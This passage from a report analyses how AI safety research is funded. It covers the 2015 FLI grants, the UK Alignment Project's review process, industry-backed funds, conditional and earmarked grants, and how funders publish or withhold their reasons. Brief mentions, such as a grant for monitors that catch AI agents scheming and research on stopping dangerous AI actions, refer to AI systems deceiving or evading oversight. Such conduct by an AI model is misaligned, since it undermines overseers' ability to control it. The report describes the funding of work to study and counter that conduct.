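Open Philanthropy, then a joint project of GiveWell and Good Ventures, gave FLI $1,186,000 for the call. Its staff had read the first-round applications with help from Dario Amodei, a technical adviser who later co-founded Anthropic, and concluded that $6 million would leave promising projects unfunded. Around May, they told FLI to expect at least $1 million. After attending the panel's meeting, they settled on a sum that would cover every proposal the panel considered among the strongest.

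A matching sponsor usually commits money before anyone knows which projects it will fund. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, could see which proposals would otherwise go unfunded and decide whether they were worth funding. Its grant was also free of the restriction on Musk's money, so it could pay for short projects.

Open Philanthropy thought these proposals would very probably not have been funded without its help, because Musk's contribution to the first round was limited to $6 million. FLI could in principle have raised that limit by drawing on the other $4 million of his gift, but Open Philanthropy thought this unlikely. If FLI would have done so, Open Philanthropy's grant in effect paid for later projects instead.

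It was less sure that the projects needed this call for proposals, and thought some would fairly likely have found money elsewhere. This did not worry it much, because it also wanted the field's first formal call to go well, since good academics who applied and got nothing might have lost interest in AI safety.

Even a funder with this much access had trouble getting a neutral account from the organisation it was funding. FLI was advising Open Philanthropy on the proposals while also asking it for money. Before the second round, FLI passed on an estimate of the number of high-quality proposals, based on a poll of reviewers. Open Philanthropy read the proposals and found significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate had implied, whereas a small donor would have had only the estimate to go on.

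GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) lists Open Philanthropy's own ties to the people involved. An analyst who took part in the decision was a friend and former colleague of a man who helped run the call. One applicant was a paid scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy. MIRI submitted two proposals, and its executive director shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. In such a small field, a funder could hardly have found knowledgeable staff with no connections to the applicants. But the ties are a reason to give somewhat less weight to Open Philanthropy's praise for the panel's decisions, and readers can make that adjustment only because GiveWell disclosed the ties.

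### What is known of the 2015 results

Grantees had to report to FLI once a year. Open Philanthropy planned to discuss the reports with FLI, track publications and conference talks, and write publicly about the projects' progress. It did not expect to be able to judge the projects' success confidently, because it valued them mainly for their long-term effect on the field.

The career of one grantee, Paul Christiano, shows why it is hard to tell what difference the grants made. In 2015 FLI funded him to work on how AI systems can learn human values. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and did foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour. A funder hoping to build a field would want a grantee to go on to related work like this, but Christiano was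 already interested in the problem and might have had much the same career without the grant.

### The Alignment Project

AISI opened the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with about £15 million. This was a substantial addition to a narrow field: according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Open Philanthropy had put around $12 million into technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. The project offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million, and more in some cases. Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025) adds that researchers could also get access to computing worth up to £5 million.

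By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, and AISI announced awards to 60 projects. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists the backers, which include:

- public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia
- the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and Amazon's cloud computing business
- philanthropic funders such as Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund
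- private investors, who can buy shares in companies that apply

If the whole £27 million went to the 60 projects, the average grant was £450,000. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* and *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explain how reviewers narrowed down the applications.

| Step | Who was responsible | Proposals left |
|---|---|---|
| Short expressions of interest | Applicants from 466 institutions in 42 countries | Over 800 |
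| First review | AISI's "research sponsors", who also advise applicants | 101 |
| Revision over three or four weeks | Each applicant, with a research sponsor | 101 |
| Final assessment | A panel without the sponsors, then a selection board | 60 |

Reviewers passed an application only if they judged the proposal relevant, feasible, innovative and likely to lead to something usable, and the team able to deliver it. AISI kept the sponsors off the final panel because they might favour proposals they had helped to write. This was a sensible precaution, but the sponsors had already carried out the first review, which eliminated seven of every eight applicants.

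That review was also meant to be quick. UK AISI's *How to apply* gives 10 September 2025 as the deadline for expressions of interest and 17 September as the date for results. The forms allowed about 1,200 words on the problem, the timetable and the budget, so 800 full-length applications would contain nearly a million words. Some presumably arrived early, but a week is a short time to judge unfamiliar ideas from economics or cognitive science.

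In February the government expected to open a second round that summer. But by August UK AISI told researchers in *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

### What the advisers do

The project has seven advisers. Yoshua Bengio, Zico Kolter, Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln are computer scientists at universities, and Marcelo Mattar is a psychologist and neuroscientist at New York University. The others are Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, and Sydney Levine of Google DeepMind. On the project's website, UK AISI describes their job as guiding its "direction and research focus". This is different from choosing projects, but relevance to the project's aims was the first test for every application, so people who help set those aims can affect who wins.

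One award went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Bengio, who also advises the Alignment Project. LawZero is developing what it calls Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Bengio is one of the most eminent researchers in AI, and his organisation could easily have earned a grant on merit. AISI had told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first review onwards. When it announced the award, it named Bengio as LawZero's founder but did not mention his advisory role. A sentence on how the panel had dealt with his two roles would have been useful.

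Kolter chairs the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, one of the donors. He was already an adviser to the Alignment Project in 2025, before OpenAI announced its contribution, so the company did not obtain his seat by giving money.

### What a company can still influence

OpenAI gave the Alignment Project $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million. OpenAI said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money did not influence the selection process and would pay for additional projects that had already passed review.

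The timing supports this, since applicants had to submit full proposals by 15 October 2025 and OpenAI announced its gift in February 2026. At the average award of £450,000, £5.6 million pays for about 12 projects. If the reviewers had already ranked the proposals, OpenAI's money could move the cut-off from, say, the 48th proposal to the 60th without changing their order.

The project's rules are looser than OpenAI's statement. Under UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria". A company could therefore have a say in selection, so OpenAI's promise not to influence this round matters, but it does not bind Anthropic, Microsoft or OpenAI itself in a later round.

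A company can also influence the research in ways that have nothing to do with scoring:

- **The terms of a grant.** Funders other than AISI may use their own agreements, and UK AISI told applicants that any limits on publication would depend partly on where the money came from. A researcher should find out which funder's agreement they are signing.
- **Use of the results.** Researchers own what they produce, but the Alignment Project gets a free licence to use it and can pass that licence on to others. In principle, these could include a company that helped pay for the work.
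- **Future money.** A programme that wants another £5.6 million has a reason to avoid projects that would embarrass the donor. Researchers who hope to apply again have a similar reason to be careful.

OpenAI thinks AI companies are best placed to do research that needs their most advanced models and a lot of computing power, and that independent researchers should explore conceptual and theoretical ideas. This division is reasonable on cost, but it would leave outsiders doing less of the work most likely to find faults in OpenAI's own models. The Alignment Project supports experiments as well as theory, and offers computing power for them.

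The AI Safety Fund has less separation between the companies that fund it and the organisation that runs its grants. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in late 2023 with philanthropic partners including Jaan Tallinn, and it has received over $10 million. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran it at first but announced in June 2025 that it was closing down. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the same four companies founded, then took over.

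The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes 11 awards, worth more than $5 million in total, chosen from over 100 proposals. One funds Apollo Research to build monitors that catch AI agents scheming, and several fund research on whether AI could help people carry out biological or cyber attacks. These subjects are awkward for AI companies, which is some evidence that the companies weren't using the fund to avoid criticism. But the Forum says only that the proposals went through "a rigorous review process", and doesn't name the reviewers. The Alignment Project has a government institute between the companies and the grantees, while the AI Safety Fund no longer has an equivalent.

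### A grant that depends on growth

Part of Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution, the alignment organisation that Timaeus merged into, is conditional. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million is a base sum and the other $52 million depends on "a combination of hiring success and compute needs". Coefficient Giving confirms the total on its website but does not describe the split.

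Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) dates the announcement to the week of 10 July, a month after Resolution was founded. The founders include Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, and others from the AISI team that ran the Alignment Project. They had a confirmed grant six weeks after their first conversation with Coefficient Giving. The Alignment Project's £27 million is about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used. Resolution's base sum alone is three times that total, which its founders had been able to offer across 60 projects.

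Resolution works on making alignment research more rigorous, partly by using AI to do some of it. Within that broad aim, it can switch from one line of work to another without losing the $52 million. If Coefficient Giving had earmarked the money for one method, Resolution could have received it without hiring good people, but would have needed permission to change methods.

A condition like this guards against the shortage of skilled people that delayed the Singularity Institute's papers. Under the Resolution grant, Coefficient Giving can use the $52 million elsewhere if good researchers are scarce. The reference to computing also makes sense for an organisation that hopes to automate research, since it might need more machines instead of more staff.

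The condition could also lead Resolution to hire people it would otherwise turn down. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff in two years, but did not explain in its grant announcement how much money a given number of hires would release. The risk is smaller if Coefficient Giving judges the quality of the new staff as well as their number. Coefficient Giving has been encouraging its stronger grantees to raise salaries and spend more on computing, although it doesn't think every organisation should grow.

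Coefficient Giving will be Resolution's only funder at first, so Resolution has good reason to care what Coefficient Giving thinks of its research, even though the money isn't earmarked. Resolution plans to raise money from other funders once it has results to show them.

### The case for paying for a subject

Earmarking can bring new people into a field. Open Philanthropy described the 2015 grants as the first explicitly meant for mainstream academic work on AI safety. Unrestricted gifts to universities would almost certainly not have had the same effect, because few departments planned to spend their own money on AI safety. Fungibility is therefore a smaller problem here than it was for the Singularity Institute's papers.

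The Alignment Project recruited even more widely. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are using the theory of incentives and information to study how to control AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on a method of training AI with more predictable results. Silverstein helped develop the method before the grant, which will pay to test it at a larger scale. A large test of an existing idea may still be new work, though researchers sometimes relabel existing interests to suit a call for proposals.

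Accountability is easier too. The Alignment Project normally pays each month for work already done, once the researcher has reported on agreed milestones. These milestones show whether the work was done, but not whether it was worthwhile. At the end, AISI checks a final report against the promised outcomes, and funders can ask for some of the money back if a project fails without good reason.

Some donors can give only for a stated purpose. A government department would find it hard to give unrestricted money to a group that might use it to lobby the government, and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* rules out spending on lobbying. Private funders set similar limits. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI Research Agenda* (2026) excludes research that focuses on advocating particular policies or laws. If such donors couldn't earmark their grants, they might not give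 at all.

### The case against

Researchers adjust their plans to what they think a funder wants. In 2015 FLI advised finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy that they were thinking of withdrawing, partly because the sums were too small to justify the work of applying. Those applicants stayed, but some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that the pressure to keep budgets small was one reason the awards included little on deep learning, the technique behind most of the recent progress in AI.

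The Alignment Project's call was nominally broad. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* covers how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. But it describes some topics in more detail than others. UK AISI acknowledged that this was mostly because its own teams and collaborators had worked on those topics, and that the extra detail did not make them more important. It also invited proposals on other topics. Even so, applicants who want their proposals judged relevant will feel safer choosing a problem that AISI has already described at length.

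Competing for grants also takes researchers' time. If each of the 800 expressions of interest took two days, together they took about 1,600 working days, or roughly seven years of one person's work. Applicants who missed the shortlist received no individual feedback, so most of them learned little. The short form in the first round limited the time spent, and 59% of those who then wrote a full application won a grant.

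Earmarked grants can carry small restrictions that matter a good deal to the recipient. AISI recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly, and six to 24 months for the programme in general. Its cost rules exclude staff training and any reserve for unexpected expenses. If a researcher moves to another university, the grant agreement ends. Because grants are paid in arrears, the recipient has to cover at least a month's wages before any money arrives, which is harder for a new nonprofit than for a university like Stanford. AISI allowed some flexibility, such as advance payment in exceptional cases and a later start for teams that needed to hire.

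The last problem is overheads, the costs of rent, accounting and administration that a project shares with the rest of an organisation. Funders often limit how much of these they will pay. FLI's limit in 2015 was 15%, and some applicants were unsure whether they were supposed to negotiate it with their universities. Schmidt Sciences allows 10% of the whole award. OpenAI's *Indirect costs / overhead policy*, for one of the company's grant programmes, allows universities 10% of direct costs. AISI is more generous, letting applicants claim either 20% of labour costs or a figure they calculate themselves.

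Suppose a university project has direct costs of $200,000, including $150,000 in wages, and its share of the overheads is $60,000.

| Rule | Overheads paid | Left for the university |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: 10% of direct costs | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Schmidt Sciences: 10% of the whole award | $22,222 | $37,778 |
| FLI in 2015: 15%, if measured against direct costs | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| AISI: 20% of labour costs | $30,000 | $30,000 |
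| AISI: calculated overheads, if AISI accepts them | $60,000 | $0 |

The recipient has to pay the remainder from unrestricted money, so the earmarked grant uses up general funds instead of freeing them. A small nonprofit with the same costs and $100,000 of general support would spend more than a third of it on the overheads of one Schmidt Sciences grant. The true loss may be smaller, because an organisation that already has an office and an accountant can often take on another project without paying much more for either. But a group funded entirely by grants with a 10% limit on overheads may be unable to pay for an office and an accountant in the first place.

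## Funds and reviewers that publish their reasons

Several funders and independent reviewers publish the reasons for their choices, which tax returns don't include. A donor with $500 can't interview researchers or sit on a review panel, but can read the opinions of someone who has. These accounts may cover what the funder hoped a grant would do, where the money went, what the recipient produced, or whether the work made AI safer. Most describe the funder's hopes well but give much less detail on the rest.

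### The Long-Term Future Fund's payout reports

The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations and makes small grants, many of them to individuals, for work on risks from advanced AI and biotechnology. It is part of EA Funds, which grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Most of the fund's managers have other jobs in the field.

The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) report covers 21 grants totaling $875,150. One was $30,000 for Alex Turner, a doctoral student who wanted time away from teaching to work on impact measures, ways of getting an AI system to pursue a goal without changing much else in the world. His entry contains an extract from his application, followed by the opinion of Oliver Habryka, the manager who recommended the grant.

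Habryka admired how Turner had taught himself the subject. Turner had reviewed mathematics textbooks in public, asked for criticism early and quickly contributed something new. But Habryka thought impact measures were very unlikely to lead to much progress on the central problems of AI alignment. He recommended the grant because other researchers he trusted were excited about the work, and wrote that without their support he would probably have recommended less money or none.

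This entry is unusually useful because a donor can see that the fund was backing a person more than an idea, and that the fund's own manager doubted the idea. The main omission is the names of the researchers who had reassured Habryka.

Other entries gave donors less information. Alex Zhu, another manager, recommended $30,000 each for three independent researchers and gave much the same reasons each time: their research looked promising, and he learned a lot about AI safety whenever they talked. He disclosed that he had founded a company with one of them and said that MIRI's researchers would assess the quality of all three projects. Readers couldn't check Zhu's impressions, but they could see how much of the $90,000 depended on them.

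The fund's reports later fell behind its grantmaking. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2023* (2023) report, the fund made 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023. Fifty-two grantees, who received a total of $1.41 million, asked the fund not to report on them publicly. The report gives the fund's reserves as of July 2023, so donors waited about a year and a half to read about the earliest grants.

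In *May 2023 to March 2024*, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) reported on 141 grants but discussed only six, and listed most of the others publicly without discussion. Thirteen grantees asked for no public report and 25 asked to be anonymous. Together they received $1.32 million, about a quarter of what the fund paid out.

Because the managers reported late, they could sometimes include what had happened after they made a grant. For example, the fund gave Joshua Clymer $1,500 for computing power to test whether AI models trained to follow instructions on easy tasks also follow them on hard ones. He published a paper and a benchmark, and found that the models don't naturally do this.

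The fund had also paid Logan Smith $40,000 every six months for two years. His team published results on sparse autoencoders, a technique for finding interpretable patterns inside a language model. Linch Zhang, the report's main author, counted work of this kind among the most meaningful advances of 2023, which is about as close as the report comes to showing a grant's effect on the field. A senior researcher who saw a draft strongly objected that similar work at Anthropic was much more valuable. Zhang included the objection and admitted that he lacked the expertise to settle it.

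Zhang and colleagues warned that the six grants were probably unrepresentative of the average grant, and certainly of the marginal grant, the one an extra donation would pay for. For a better idea of marginal grants, they referred donors to a list of hypothetical applications that the fund would narrowly reject. The previous report had a cruder guide: under its new, stricter standard, the fund would not have made 28% of its earlier 2022 grants.

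### Open Philanthropy's match for the fund

In 2022 Open Philanthropy supplied between 40% and 45% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money, and the fund's chair also worked at Open Philanthropy. In the summer of 2023 the two organisations agreed to separate. Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grants with a six-month 2x match, paying up to $3.5 million each to the Long-Term Future Fund and a sister fund, the EA Infrastructure Fund. It would not match gifts from very large funders, because it wanted both funds to find a broader group of supporters.

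Linch Zhang argued for the match on the Effective Altruism Forum (Linch, 2023). With fixed grants, he explained, Open Philanthropy could respond to an extra dollar raised by giving a dollar less and spending it on its other projects, so the donor would in effect have given to Open Philanthropy. With the match, each dollar donated brought in two more until the matching money ran out.

Open Philanthropy told donors not to take the match as a strong endorsement, and said it would otherwise probably have spent the money on other grants to reduce long-term risks. The match was therefore worth most to donors who preferred the fund to those grants. This suited the match's purpose of amplifying the judgement of people outside Open Philanthropy.

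EA Funds had expected about $720,000 in donations to the Long-Term Future Fund over the six months. By 13 September the fund had raised about $1.1 million, including firm promises, and by 21 December donors had filled the match. Because the match rate was 2x, they must have given at least $1.75 million to release the full $3.5 million. The match probably helped, but the fund was also telling donors that it was unusually short of money. Habryka called the next $430,000 in gifts, together with the match, one of the best opportunities he had seen as a grantmaker, though he also said he had reservations about the fund and its future.

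Once the Long-Term Future Fund's match was full, EA Funds told donors that further gifts to that fund would bring in nothing from Open Philanthropy. It added that the Infrastructure Fund had used only $1.3 million of its $3.5 million match and would probably not use it all, so donors with no strong preference might do better to give there. Donors need this information to work out what a match is worth, and the Singularity Institute's donors seldom had it.

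Open Philanthropy's payment is harder to trace. Open Philanthropy lists two grants to EA Funds, totalling $5,026,513, that may include the match. But its three-sentence description doesn't mention a match and gives one total for both funds and some of their operating expenses.

### Open Philanthropy's reviews of MIRI

Before making its first grant to MIRI in 2016, Open Philanthropy ran something close to a peer review. It asked MIRI for five of its best recent results. Two of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers reviewed each of the four that MIRI had written up. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student acted as outside reviewers. Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their impressions.

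The reviewers mostly found MIRI's work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", although one paper did better. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce unsupervised in one to three years. Its advisers also doubted that solving MIRI's chosen problems would be crucial to making AI safe. Open Philanthropy therefore decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years and gave MIRI $500,000.

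Open Philanthropy gave several reasons for funding MIRI at all. Few people were qualified to judge the research, so Open Philanthropy's own assessment could easily be wrong. MIRI had drawn attention to the problem of giving AI the right values when hardly anyone else was working on it. Part of the grant also compensated MIRI for the time its staff had spent on the review.

MIRI (2016) called the criticisms generally reasonable and the detail valuable. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, answered the reviewers point by point, in the kind of exchange that few donors to any research organisation get to read. One reviewer asked for natural examples in which a new algorithm did better than earlier ones, and Soares agreed that the paper needed them. Another doubted that a problem in formal logic would matter to AI systems that reason by rules of thumb.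 Soares replied that if those rules approximate something that doesn't work, they probably won't work well either.

MIRI had predicted before the review that the reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made real progress. If MIRI was right, the poor reviews were weak evidence against its research, and adding more reviewers would not have helped. Open Philanthropy acknowledged the prediction but had no compelling alternative to the review.

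Its later grants to MIRI were larger, and its explanations became shorter.

| Grant for general support | Amount | Published explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | A long report and expert reviews |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 over three years | Two main reasons |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 over two years | Much the same pros and cons as before; a committee set the amount |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 over two years | The same as in 2019 |

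The 2016 grant, which Open Philanthropy explained most fully, was only about 3% of this money.

Open Philanthropy (2017) based its second grant to MIRI largely on one very positive review of a MIRI result about reasoning under uncertainty in mathematics. It described the unnamed reviewer as an outstanding machine learning researcher, and said its advisers were still sceptical on balance. It had kept the first grant small partly because a large one might have looked like a stronger endorsement than it intended. By 2017 it had made more grants in the field and worried less about this.

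Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) attributes the size of that grant to the "aggregated judgments" of a committee, and Open Philanthropy gave the same explanation for its 2020 grant. According to MIRI (2020), the 2020 grant and the money still due from the 2019 grant would together cover about 60% of its expected budget for two years. Donors could therefore see that Open Philanthropy was paying for most of MIRI's work, but not what Open Philanthropy now thought of the research.

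Ten days after MIRI announced the first grant, Open Philanthropy had explained why it would publish less. Karnofsky (2016), in *Update on How We’re Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, wrote that it no longer described every grant in detail. He gave several reasons:

- Two blog posts about its work on AI risk had taken more than 70 hours of his own time, and still gave only an outline of its thinking.
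- General readers seldom offered useful criticism, so it relied on experts for that.
- Opponents could use the details to anticipate what its grantees would do, or to harass people.
- Readers might misunderstand its reasons, which could damage its reputation.

Karnofsky also distinguished Open Philanthropy from GiveWell, which recommends charities to the public and looks for ones it can justify with public evidence. Open Philanthropy dropped that requirement, so it could support riskier projects whose merits are harder to explain.

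These are good reasons not to publish everything, but weaker reasons for explaining a $7.7 million grant in only one paragraph. As a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out, a funder can publish much more than a paragraph without publishing its full internal analysis. A page on how opinions within the committee differed would have taken far less than 70 hours to write.

### Manifund and Trace

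On Manifund, applicants post their proposals and budgets, and funders discuss them in public before or after giving. Donors can see a project's plans long before they would appear in a payout report. Applicants can also answer criticism themselves.

The Long-Term Future Fund raised money there too. On its page, the fund asked Manifund's regranters, who give away budgets that Manifund assigns them, to disclose any money they had ever received from the fund if they recommended a donation to it. It asked those who had received money in the past year, or expected to apply in the next, not to donate. This was sensible, because a grantmaker who hopes for a grant from the fund has a reason to be generous to it. But it was only a request, and a donor would have had to check the fund's grants to see whether regranters had followed it.

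In a progress update on Manifund, Zhang reported that the fund had spent both the Manifund donations and Open Philanthropy's matching money. He linked to the fund's list of grants, where donors could look up the recipients, and to its payout report for the period to March 2024. He admitted that the fund had published nothing more recent. The update is good evidence that Open Philanthropy paid the match, and it shows where the money went, but it doesn't report what the recipients achieved.

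Manifund's *Trace* gathers AI safety grants from public sources into one database, arranged by grant, funder and recipient. A donor can use a database like this to see whether a group already has several large funders, which affects how much a small gift adds. But *Trace* can't include grants that are missing from its sources, and it itemises little of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund's giving.

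Even well-documented grants can be easy to count twice. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* (2020) gives $6,243,750 for the MIRI grant that Open Philanthropy lists at $7,703,750. The other $1.46 million came from Ben Delo, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who was giving through Open Philanthropy. Both figures are correct, but adding them counts most of the grant twice.

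### Independent reviewers

Funders tend to explain the grants they made, but donors also want to know how the alternatives compare. Every December from 2016 to 2021, a writer using the name Larks reviewed the year's research from the main AI safety groups and compared the groups as places to donate.

The 2017 comparison shows how an independent reviewer can help readers interpret donors' published reasons. Larks looked at other people's reasons for supporting MIRI and complained that Open Philanthropy had not compared MIRI with any other organisation. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), had also published his reasons for giving to MIRI. Larks pointed out that donating to his own employer would have been inappropriate, so Cotton-Barratt's choice revealed little about whether MIRI was better than FHI. A reader who saw only Cotton-Barratt's endorsement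 might easily have missed this.

Larks's reviews mainly assessed outputs, since the research papers were available. This approach works less well for groups that publish little or work mostly with governments. It also takes a great deal of unpaid reading, and the amount of research grew every year.

Zvi's 2025 list covers more kinds of organisation, including policy groups, and draws on what he learned as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Readers can sort the web version by mission, funding needed or his confidence. Since he had little time for each group, he advises anyone giving a substantial sum to do their own research.

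The list is also deliberately one-sided. He leaves out, without comment, any organisation that he thinks is a poor use of extra money or would be hurt by his full opinion, and he will remove any group that asks. An organisation may therefore be missing because he judged it a bad choice, never looked at it, or removed it at its own request. This makes the list useful for finding candidates but not for checking an organisation a donor already has in mind.

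He also warns about adverse selection. A large funder has probably already paid for any project whose merits are obvious, so the obvious candidates that still need money may be those that other funders turned down. He thinks small donors do best when they know something that the big funders don't, for example from working with the researcher. A published list can't give them this knowledge.

### Critics who follow the money

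Funders publish their grants for donors and other philanthropists, but critics also read these records. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, had said public distrust of AI was manufactured. He cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who had documented hundreds of organisations that warn about AI and traced much of their money to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

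Weiss-Blatt's total at that time was more than $1 billion in donations from these donors to efforts to study or reduce existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. The total includes research as well as campaigning, so it isn't the cost of a campaign to make people distrust AI. Her figures support the claim, also clear from the funders' own records, that a few donors pay for much of this work. Her figures don't show that the money caused the distrust, since people may worry about AI for many other reasons, such as their jobs.

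The Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* adds the $5.9 billion that donors linked to effective altruism and Anthropic have already spent to the $37.8 billion they have publicly promised. Donors have not yet given away about 86% of that total. It also covers political donations and other causes besides AI safety, so it can't be compared with the roughly half a billion dollars that AI safety funders gave in 2025.

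Grant records support narrow claims better than broad ones. In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first group of Horizon fellows, who work on technology policy. By 2023 fellows whose salaries it funded were working in the Department of Defense, the State Department and two congressional committees that deal with AI. This supports the conclusion that Open Philanthropy was paying people close to AI policymaking, but not that they changed any particular decision.

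This scrutiny was one of Karnofsky's worries, but it is also a benefit of openness. People affected by AI policy have a reasonable interest in knowing who funds the advice, even if they would never donate.

### What openness costs

The most obvious drawback of publishing reasons is the staff time it takes. If the Long-Term Future Fund had spent two hours explaining each of its 141 grants and checking the text with the recipient, it would have needed 282 hours, or about seven weeks of full-time work for one person. That is little work relative to $5.4 million in grants. But in 2023 EA Funds had only one full-time employee, and the same hours could have gone to answering applicants, who often need a quick decision.

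Publishing reasons makes candour harder to protect. Open Philanthropy didn't name the outside reviewers of MIRI's papers. It named its four technical advisers but offered to publish their reviews without showing who wrote which, and even then only three agreed. MIRI's staff also read Open Philanthropy's account before it was published. This helps to catch mistakes, but a funder may soften a criticism if it knows the recipient will see it first. Open Philanthropy worried that good organisations might avoid working with it if that exposed them to public criticism.

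Under an earlier policy, Open Philanthropy wanted the option to write little about a grant when the recipient was uncomfortable, without the short page looking unusual. This protects the recipient only if donors can't tell whether a page is short because the recipient was uncomfortable or because the staff were busy.

Publishing reasons is riskier for rejected applicants. The Long-Term Future Fund received 825 applications in the eleven months to March 2024 and accepted 159. Donors could learn a lot from its reasons for rejecting the others, but a public rejection could hurt a young researcher's reputation for years. The fund's list of hypothetical applications was a good compromise because it showed donors the fund's standard for accepting applications without embarrassing anyone.

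The compromise doesn't help a donor who is considering a real project. Zhang has described cases where the fund rejected a project that had looked good, often because of surprising private information. If the fund keeps that information to itself, another donor may pay for the project without knowing about the problem.

Some research is also dangerous to describe. The fund gave $17,000 to an anonymous researcher who was looking for weaknesses in the security of new biotechnology. Zhang explained that he had consulted an academic in the field and another biosecurity researcher. He thought it might be the fund's most valuable biosecurity grant of the year. He left out the details that he and the researcher thought unsafe to share. Donors still have to trust him, but they know how he checked the project.

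Zhang had nevertheless become warier of anonymous grants. He suspected that some grantees asked for anonymity only because having a publicly known funder can be annoying, though at least one colleague disagreed. A fund could reduce the problem by stating how many requests for anonymity concern dangerous information and how many concern personal privacy.

### Whether published reasons bring in donations

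Nobody seems to have tested whether donors give more when a funder explains its grants. A fund could test this fairly easily by sending all its past donors the same appeal, adding a payout report for a randomly chosen half, and comparing what the two groups give.

The existing evidence is much weaker. In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund received an unexpected donation of about $715,000, but before it had published its explanations of that round's grants. The fund's managers wrote far more for the public in the year when donors filled the match, but the match or the fund's shortage of money could explain those donations just as well.

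One commenter on the match announcement had long thought of the two funds as a slush fund that Open Philanthropy and EA Funds' parent charity used to give money to their friends. After Zhang linked to a long payout report, the commenter thanked him and praised the report's openness, but then complained that the movement lacked expertise in how diseases spread through the air and tended to fund people it already knew.

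## The Survival and Flourishing Fund's matching pledges and MIRI's 2025 fundraiser

Open Philanthropy's match for the Long-Term Future Fund was temporary, but in 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) made matching a regular part of its grantmaking. Applicants could ask for some or all of their grant as a matching pledge, which SFF's funder pays only in proportion to outside donations. The largest pledge went to MIRI, which used it that December in its first fundraiser in six years.

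### How the S-Process turns opinions into grants

SFF recommends grants through the S-Process, short for Simulation Process. Each recommender gives every application a marginal value function, an estimate of how much good the next dollar would do at each level of funding. For example, a recommender may think a group's first $100,000 is very valuable because it pays the only researcher, but that anything above $500,000 would do little good. The recommenders discuss the applications and revise their functions during the round.

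The funder, usually Jaan Tallinn, enters functions for the recommenders themselves, describing how valuable he thinks it is to let each of them direct more of his money. Software combines the two sets of estimates, and Tallinn can adjust the results before he finalizes the grants.

According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the system favours applications that at least one recommender is excited about over those that all of them mildly like. If one recommender wants to give a group $300,000 and the others want to give it nothing, the group can still get a large grant from the money that Tallinn lets that recommender direct.

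Twelve recommenders took part in 2025, six in the Main Track and three in each of two smaller tracks on AI's effects on fairness and freedom. SFF also used a simulated recommender whose functions averaged everyone else's. Most applicants had already received a speculation grant, a quicker award that SFF later deducts from the main recommendation.

### The terms of a matching pledge

An applicant sets most of the terms of its own pledge. Under the rules in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*, it chooses:

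- the match rate, from 0.25x to 4x
- a baseline, the amount it wants as a standard grant before any of the money becomes a pledge
- the amount of outside donations it hopes to have matched
- a deadline, from a list of four dates
- any donors whose gifts it does not want matched

The part of a recommendation up to the baseline is a standard grant. The next part is a pledge, capped at the target for outside donations multiplied by the match rate. Any remainder is also a standard grant.

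SFF's example is an imaginary Beta Institute, which asks for a baseline of $35,000 and a 2x match on up to $50,000 of donations. S is therefore $35,000 and M is $100,000.

| Total recommended | Standard grant | Matching pledge | Donations needed to claim the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $20,000 | $0 | $0 |
| $100,000 | $35,000 | $65,000 | $32,500 |
| $250,000 | $150,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |

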